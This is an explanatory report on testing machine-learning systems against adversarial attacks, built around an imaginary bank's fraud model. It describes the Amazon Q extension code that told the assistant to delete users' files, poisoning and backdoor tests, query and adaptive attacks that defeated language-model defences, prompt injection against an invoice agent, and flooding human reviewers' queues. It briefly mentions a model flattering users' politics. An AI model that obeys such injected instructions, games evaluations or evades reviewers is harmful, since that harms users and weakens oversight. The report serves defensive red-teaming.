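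In July 2025, somebody used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to an extension for the Amazon Q programming assistant. The code was written to start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Although the incident resembles prompt injection, the attacker changed the software itself, so Amazon would have had the same problem even if the assistant resisted every injection.

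### The dispute over how much this matters

Sceptics argue that criminals rarely use the methods that researchers study. The best-known statement of this view is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by Apruzzese's team. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team, drawn from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

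*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are more practical than gradient attacks against systems that detect network intrusions. It reasons that an intruder has no access to the model's gradients, outsiders can't readily query the system, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. The paper uses this to argue that expensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit, so it isn't a neutral source, but the recorded crimes fit its account, since the criminals used wigs, edited logos and an app that animates photographs.

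These materials are also cheap. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a criminal case from Guangzhou in which makers of fake verification videos paid 50 to 100 yuan (roughly 7 to 15 dollars) per photograph. A thief would spend 2,000 dollars on false accounts to locate the decision boundary of the imaginary bank's fraud model.

Victims still lose money to flaws in models even if criminals never compute a gradient. Some query attacks don't use gradients at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point in reply to sceptics but cites no recorded case.

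The claim that attackers lack access to the model is also weaker outside network security. In March 2025, researchers at Skyld recovered image models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were encrypted on the phone, but the app has to decrypt a model before using it, and the researchers copied those models once they were decrypted. Copying a model this way gives an attacker its weights. The bank's fraud model is safer from this because it runs on the bank's own servers.

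The opposing view is that attacks are common but victims seldom notice or report them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it gives no figure and cites another work for the claim. It is more useful in explaining why practitioners might miss attacks. Their awareness of security is generally low, and even those who know the risks struggle to judge how secure their own models are.

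Surveys of practitioners about security issues measure awareness at least as much as they measure attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a questionnaire on whether respondents have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and how severe it was. Someone who answers "no" may have had no attacks or may have overlooked them, and a "yes" might refer to a leaked password rather than an attack on a model.

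Databases also lag behind events. MITRE ATLAS didn't add the December 2022 case of the phishing logos until September 2025. Only one of its 18 incidents dates from 2026, which probably reflects this delay as well as the number of attacks.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, or about 670 queries per account. MITRE ATLAS's account of the incident does not report that any court has tested the accusation, and large companies have far more money than a card thief. If the accusation is accurate, though, it is a real case of developers spreading queries across thousands of accounts.

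The last argument on this side is that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. This has already happened with forged documents. FinCEN finds that generative tools have greatly reduced the resources needed to make convincing fakes, and ProKYC's customers don't need to understand how its videos work. The automated tools described in the previous section also found thousands of working prompt injection attacks, but researchers were running those tools.

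The claim that AI agents will help criminals exploit fraud models is still a forecast. None of the 18 incidents in MITRE ATLAS involves a criminal who used an AI agent to search for another model's flaws. An agent could probably write the code for a query attack in minutes, so the attacker wouldn't need to be a skilled programmer or hire one. But the agent would still need the bank's answers to its queries, and somebody would have to pay for the accounts. Capable agents should therefore help most where queries are cheap or the attacker can copy the model, and less where the bank checks identities carefully.

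### What missing records can show

A successful evasion leaves little evidence. Suppose 20 of the 100 frauds that the imaginary bank misses each month came from a thief who had mapped the decision boundary. Cardholders would dispute the payments, so the bank would learn that they were fraudulent, but not how the thief had chosen them, because a payment found with a gradient can be identical to one found by luck.

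The recorded cases are not a fair sample, because attackers who succeed without being noticed are less likely to be recorded. The phishing pages stood out partly because other models had flagged them, and Skynet was an unfinished program that somebody uploaded to a public database.

How much an empty record shows depends on how likely each attack is to be recorded. If n attacks take place and each has an independent probability q of entering the record, the probability that none does is

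(1 − q)^n.

The table gives this probability for a few invented values.

| Attacks that took place | No record if q = 10% | No record if q = 1% | No record if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

If one in a hundred attacks gets recorded, having no recorded attacks is strong evidence that there haven't been thousands, but very weak evidence that there haven't been 30. If only one in a thousand gets recorded, even 300 attacks would probably leave no record. Sceptics implicitly assume that the chance of an attack being recorded is fairly high, and their opponents assume that it is low.

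Total losses provide a second check that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the method. If a new way of evading the bank's model became widespread, disputed payments would rise well above the usual 100 a month and the bank would look for the cause, though it might not notice an attacker who added only five. To estimate its own q, the bank could have staff stage 100 disguised frauds without warning the analysts, then count how many the analysts recognise as deliberate attacks on the model.

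## How a model's security is tested and what a pass shows

The imaginary bank can't tell from its losses alone whether a thief has mapped its fraud model's decision boundary, but it can hire people to try to map it. Security specialists call this red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, starts with the test's aims, the system and its likely attackers before moving on to attacks, risk assessment, repairs and a retest. The bank could follow the same order.

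### Scope and threat model

The bank first gives the testers written permission, which names the systems they may attack, the dates, and someone who can stop the test. The two sides then agree on a threat model. For example, they might assume that the thief wants goods worth 200 dollars per purchase, controls 10 of the model's 100 features, sees only whether a payment passes, and can spend 2,000 dollars on preparation.

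The testers also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Each attempt at a 200-dollar purchase costs the thief 30 dollars, so he breaks even when 15% (30/200) of his purchases pass. One possible rule is that the model fails if the testers find a repeatable kind of 200-dollar fraud that passes more often than that. The bank has to choose the limit itself. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend one, because the acceptable risk depends on the application.

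The testers record the permission, the threat model and the failure rule with a date, so that nobody can soften them after a bad result. A common error is to leave them vague. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, "Our model resists fraud" is trivial to refute if the thief may bribe the bank's engineers, and impossible to refute if the bank can declare each successful attack out of bounds afterwards.

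### An isolated copy and a baseline

The testers work on a copy of the model that has no connection to live payments. Attacks on the real system could block honest customers, and the testers' payments could poison next month's training data. The testers record the model's version, its threshold and a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights.

The copy that testers use often lacks something the real system has. If it doesn't include data on recent payments on the card, for example, the testers may report that splitting a purchase into four gets past the model, when the real system would have detected it.

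Next, the testers measure normal performance on labelled payments that the model hasn't trained on. They record the share of frauds caught and the share of honest payments blocked, overall and for each type of shop. OWASP AI Exchange also treats this measurement as a check for poisoning, since it may reveal a lasting change in the model's behaviour, but the measurement won't reveal a backdoor or a small targeted error.

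The usual mistakes are to rely on overall accuracy and to use too few frauds. If the model catches 900 of 1,000 test frauds, chance alone gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

in either direction. With only 100 test frauds, the margin is about 6 points, and the bank couldn't distinguish a drop from 90% to 87% from bad luck.

### Evasion within feasible edits

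The testers now write down which features the thief can change, by how much, and which of them change together. Within those limits, they search for payments that the model misjudges. OWASP AI Exchange describes four kinds of search:

- **Perfect knowledge:** the testers use the model's weights to compute gradients.
- **Zero knowledge:** they use only the model's answers.
- **Transfer:** they work out the attack on a surrogate model.
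- **Heuristic:** they use what they know about the subject, such as that a fraudster can split a payment.

Testers can stop as soon as they find a feasible input that would do unacceptable harm. Otherwise, they continue until they have put in as much effort as the attacker in the threat model would.

In one of the guidance's examples, a model estimates the age of horses from photographs. The tester skips the perfect-knowledge search because an attacker is very unlikely to obtain the weights. A search with queries finds only errors that are infeasible or harmless. No similar model exists to use as a surrogate, but there is a database of horse pictures with ages, and the expected attacker is an expert with several days to spare. The tester therefore trains a surrogate on the database, and one of the images made with it causes a harmful error in the target. The model fails a test it would have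 passed if the tester had stopped after the queries.

Testing with a single surrogate may give a misleading result. Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three, including both close and poor matches to the target. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they suggest about 0.55 or more for a close match and 0.35 or less for a poor one. Those thresholds come from image networks, so the bank would have to find its own.

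For every attempt, the testers record the original payment, the edits, the number of queries and the result. People often leave out the failed attempts, and then nobody can calculate a success rate. Another error is to start from frauds that the model already misses. The model misses 10% of frauds even without edits, so the testers should alter only frauds that it blocks.

### Training data and planted behaviour

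Next, the testers audit the data sources. For each source, they record who can add or change entries, what share of the training data it supplies, and whether the bank can trace an entry back to an account. Lists of data sources often cover the payments but omit the sources of the labels, such as customers who confirm blocked payments.

The testers then retrain a copy with poison that they have made themselves. In the gift-card example, 45 of 50 purchases were fraudulent. If the testers add k more labelled "honest", the score becomes

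45 / (50 + k),

which falls below the threshold of 0.80 at k = 7. A real model is less predictable, so the testers would try several doses, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They would retrain several times at each dose because training is partly random. They record the smallest dose that changes the decision and whether any of the bank's checks noticed it.

Testing one retraining may not be enough, because an attacker can shift a limit a little further every month. Afterwards, the testers have to delete the poisoned copy and its data so that nobody mistakes either for the clean version and poisons the bank's model by accident.

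To search for backdoors, the testers compare the model's fingerprint with the supplier's and try to reconstruct possible triggers. They record the kinds of triggers and effects they looked for. No practical test can show that a model has no backdoor, though people often conclude this from a search that finds nothing.

The bank could at least test how good the search is by having a second team plant ten different backdoors in ten other copies of the model, without telling the searchers what they are. Finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that it has no backdoor if the searchers found only four of the ten, and stronger evidence if they found them all, though a criminal may hide his backdoor better than the second team did.

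### The whole system

A thief has to get past the whole payment system, not just the model, so the testers repeat their best attacks through the same interface that customers use, with the account limits, alerts and human reviewers all working. They record which control stopped each attack, after how many tries, and how long an analyst took to react. An attack that gets past the model may be tolerable if an analyst sees the alert in time to stop the delivery.

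Banks may want to warn their analysts about a test, but analysts who are warned pay more attention than usual. An analyst who carefully reviews 20 alerts a day may approve almost anything when there are 400, so an attacker could flood the queue before the real attack. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing for this kind of fatigue in systems where people approve an AI agent's actions.

For agents such as the invoice assistant, testers should also send forbidden payment requests straight to the software that grants permission, bypassing the language model. If the only rule against such payments is in the model's instructions, a successful prompt injection can override it. Testers should also try long conversations, because a model that resists an attack in the first message may fail by the tenth.

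### Report, repair and retest

The test report gives the steps to reproduce each attack and its success rate, because a model's answers can vary and an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. It also lists what the testers did not try. OWASP AI Exchange counts a gap in coverage as a finding.

The simplest repair is to train the model on the examples that fooled it. Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place. The bank might block the exact payments in the report while similar ones still pass. A proper retest includes the old attacks and new ones designed to get around the repair. The testers also measure normal performance again, because a model could resist all evasion by blocking every payment, including legitimate ones.

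### Black-box and white-box audits

A tester with black-box access imitates an outsider, while one with white-box access can get closer to finding the worst-case attack because gradients show which edits do the most damage. The table compares what testers can do with each kind of access and with "outside-the-box" access to data and documents, which auditors treat separately.

| Access | What the testers can do | What a clean result supports |
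|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, see answers, try transfer attacks | Attackers with similar skill, time and money would probably fail too |
| White-box | Also compute gradients, read activations and train the model further | Known methods find no flaw even with the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine the training data, code, documents and earlier test results | The auditors recognised no weakness in how the developer built the model |

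Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, mainly because a limited number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Auditors who only send queries also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter stops their attack, they don't learn whether the model behind it would have resisted. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing anything else.

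White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. If an auditor with white-box access finds that the user's politics can't be read from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt to them, though such methods are imperfect.

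There is also a case for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the necessary minimum because such access shows how the system behaves, whatever type of model is inside. It also carries less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people are among the best at devising them.

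How much access testers need depends on what the bank wants to know. A black-box test may show whether a particular kind of thief would succeed, if the testers have similar skills and a similar budget. But Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone are a poor way to find out whether the model has a serious flaw. OWASP AI Exchange's guidance lets testers skip the white-box search when an attacker is unlikely to get the weights, while Carlini and colleagues tell testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Since the bank already has the weights, it would do best to run the white-box search anyway and give lower priority to flaws that only someone with the weights could find.

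Outside auditors often don't have that choice. Developers worry that auditors could leak their weights or trade secrets, which would harm the business. This concern is legitimate, and a leak could also help criminals, since a thief who had a leaked fraud model would not need to query the original. Casper and colleagues add that developers may also fear embarrassment or legal liability if auditors find serious problems, which is a much worse reason to refuse access.

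To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer can run the auditors' calculations on its own servers and return only the results, or let auditors work in a secure room on site. In other fields, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. These safeguards aren't perfect, because some of a model's internal values would let an auditor reconstruct its weights, and designing a secure interface is still a research problem. But the risk of leaks seems a better reason to supervise auditors' access than to deny it, especially when a failure would harm other people.

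In practice, developers still decide how much access outside testers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes outside access to the internals, code and training data of the leading models as highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, with the fullest for cases such as a model whose abilities have risen sharply. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition leads companies to reveal less to protect their advantage, although some publish their models' weights.

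Access also limits what investigators can learn after an attack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes investigators by the evidence they can reach. A bank that rents its model from a supplier typically has its own logs and settings but not the weights or training data. A regulator who investigates later may have only inputs and outputs unless the supplier cooperates.

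### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get a 2,000-dollar fraud past the whole system, and all of them fail. The true success rate needn't be zero. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If 300 attacks on a model all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

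A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. With 100 attempts, he succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The table gives this probability for tests of different sizes, assuming in each case that the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker with 10 attempts | Attacker with 100 attempts | Attacker with 1,000 attempts |
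|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need to make about 5,800 attempts and have them all fail. That is feasible for a program but hardly for a team that stages each fraud by hand.

These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false even within the test. If the 300 attempts consist of ten minor variations on each of 30 techniques, and all variations of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results and the upper bound rises to about 10%.

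The assumption is even less realistic for an attacker who learns, and the bound can then be badly misleading. In the cheque model from an earlier section, suppose a tester lightens or darkens each of the 100 patches by 0.1 at random. The forged cheque passes only if at least 85 of the changes go the right way, which happens about once in four trillion attempts. After a million failed attempts, the tester could report an upper bound of 0.0003% on the success rate. But a forger who sees the scores can use 200 queries to learn which way to change every patch, and his next cheque is certain to pass.

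The tester's bound is correct for random changes, but the forger uses each answer to choose his next change, so his chance of success rises from 0 to 100% as he learns. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

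Testers should report how hard they searched as well as how often their attacks failed. "Two specialists with access to the model's weights found nothing in three weeks" is less precise than a percentage, but it is more useful to a bank judging how well the model would resist a determined thief.

### Defences that only looked strong

A test can also find no flaws because the attack doesn't work properly. Suppose the bank rounds the brightness of each patch to the nearest 0.05 before the cheque model scores it. A tiny change to a patch now usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack then has no direction to move in and leaves the cheque as it was. The testing tool reports a success rate of 0%, which makes the rounding look like an excellent defence.

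The rounding doesn't stop the forger. A change of 0.1 still moves each rounded value by exactly 0.1, so the forger's original changes lower the log-odds by the same 2.0 as before. A tester can find these changes by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient but applying it when checking the score.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this kind of problem in seven of nine defences at a leading machine-learning conference. Some used steps like the rounding above. Others added randomness, which makes a single gradient unreliable, or used such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank towards zero or became too large to use. The researchers adapted their attacks to each cause, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the defences completely and the seventh partly. One form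 of adversarial training, which did not depend on misleading gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

They also list five signs that a gradient attack isn't working as it should:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
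- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign is a warning because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything an outsider can and more, so if he does worse than the outsider, he is using the wrong attack.

Testers can easily check for all five signs, but a model that shows none of them may still have misleading gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. It focuses mainly on defences that add random noise inside the network.

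Testers need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them to older defences. Testers also need an adaptive attack when a model combines several weak defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that such combinations were not much harder to defeat than their individual parts once the attack took the combination into account.

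In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers conclude that this kind of testing cannot be fully automated. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences for language models. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

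One likely reason is that the people who build a defence want it to work and stop looking for flaws too soon. The bank can reduce this by hiring testers who had no part in building the model and paying them extra for each serious flaw they find.

### Tools and automated red teaming

Testers can use existing tools instead of programming every attack themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM began and the Linux Foundation now hosts, includes tests for evasion, poisoning and model extraction, and works with tabular data such as payments. Foolbox tests for evasion in image models, and TextAttack tests for it in text models. For language models, testers can use Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak or Promptfoo, among others. All of these tools are at least partly open-source. OWASP AI Exchange rates them, but its ratings date from 2024 and reflect popularity more than how many flaws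 each tool finds.

Security testing tools mostly contain published attacks, so they can miss new ones. They also don't account for what a thief can change. A tool may report a successful attack that requires making an account five years older, which a thief can't do, so a tester has to remove that result or program the limit into the search.

In automated red teaming, a program such as OpenAI's GPT-Red proposes attacks, checks the results and uses them to improve its next attacks. Such systems can try far more attacks than people can, so they are well suited to regular retesting. But if they only reword a few tricks, thousands of attempts give little more evidence than a few dozen. The program that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong, so people still need to check a sample of the results.

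MITRE ATLAS, the database of attacks described in the previous section, can help testers decide what to try. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) provides repeatable test cases for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data layers. Both help testers avoid overlooking a whole kind of attack, but the bank still has to decide how much fraud to accept.

### Legal duties in the European Union

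Such guides are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make some protection compulsory for high-risk systems. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. Where appropriate, the security measures must address data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

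The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

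The imaginary bank's fraud model would probably be exempt from them even then. Annex III of the Act, which lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, includes credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It also excludes biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The convicted fraudsters in the previous section got past checks of that kind in both schemes, though outside the EU.

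For the systems it covers, the Article sets no minimum score and doesn't specify which attacks to test against. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Its wording also causes difficulties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and accidental changes in the data. The Article puts errors and faults under robustness but adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A developer could therefore test a credit model thoroughly on noisy data and still have done nothing about deliberate attacks.

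A flexible standard makes some sense, because a limit of 8/255 per pixel is meaningless for a loan application, but it also leaves room for weak tests. The checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a question about whether a provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer "yes" after running one standard attack that failed only because the gradients were misleading. An auditor who wants to know more has to ask who ran the test, what access they had, how long they searched and whether they designed any attack for that model.
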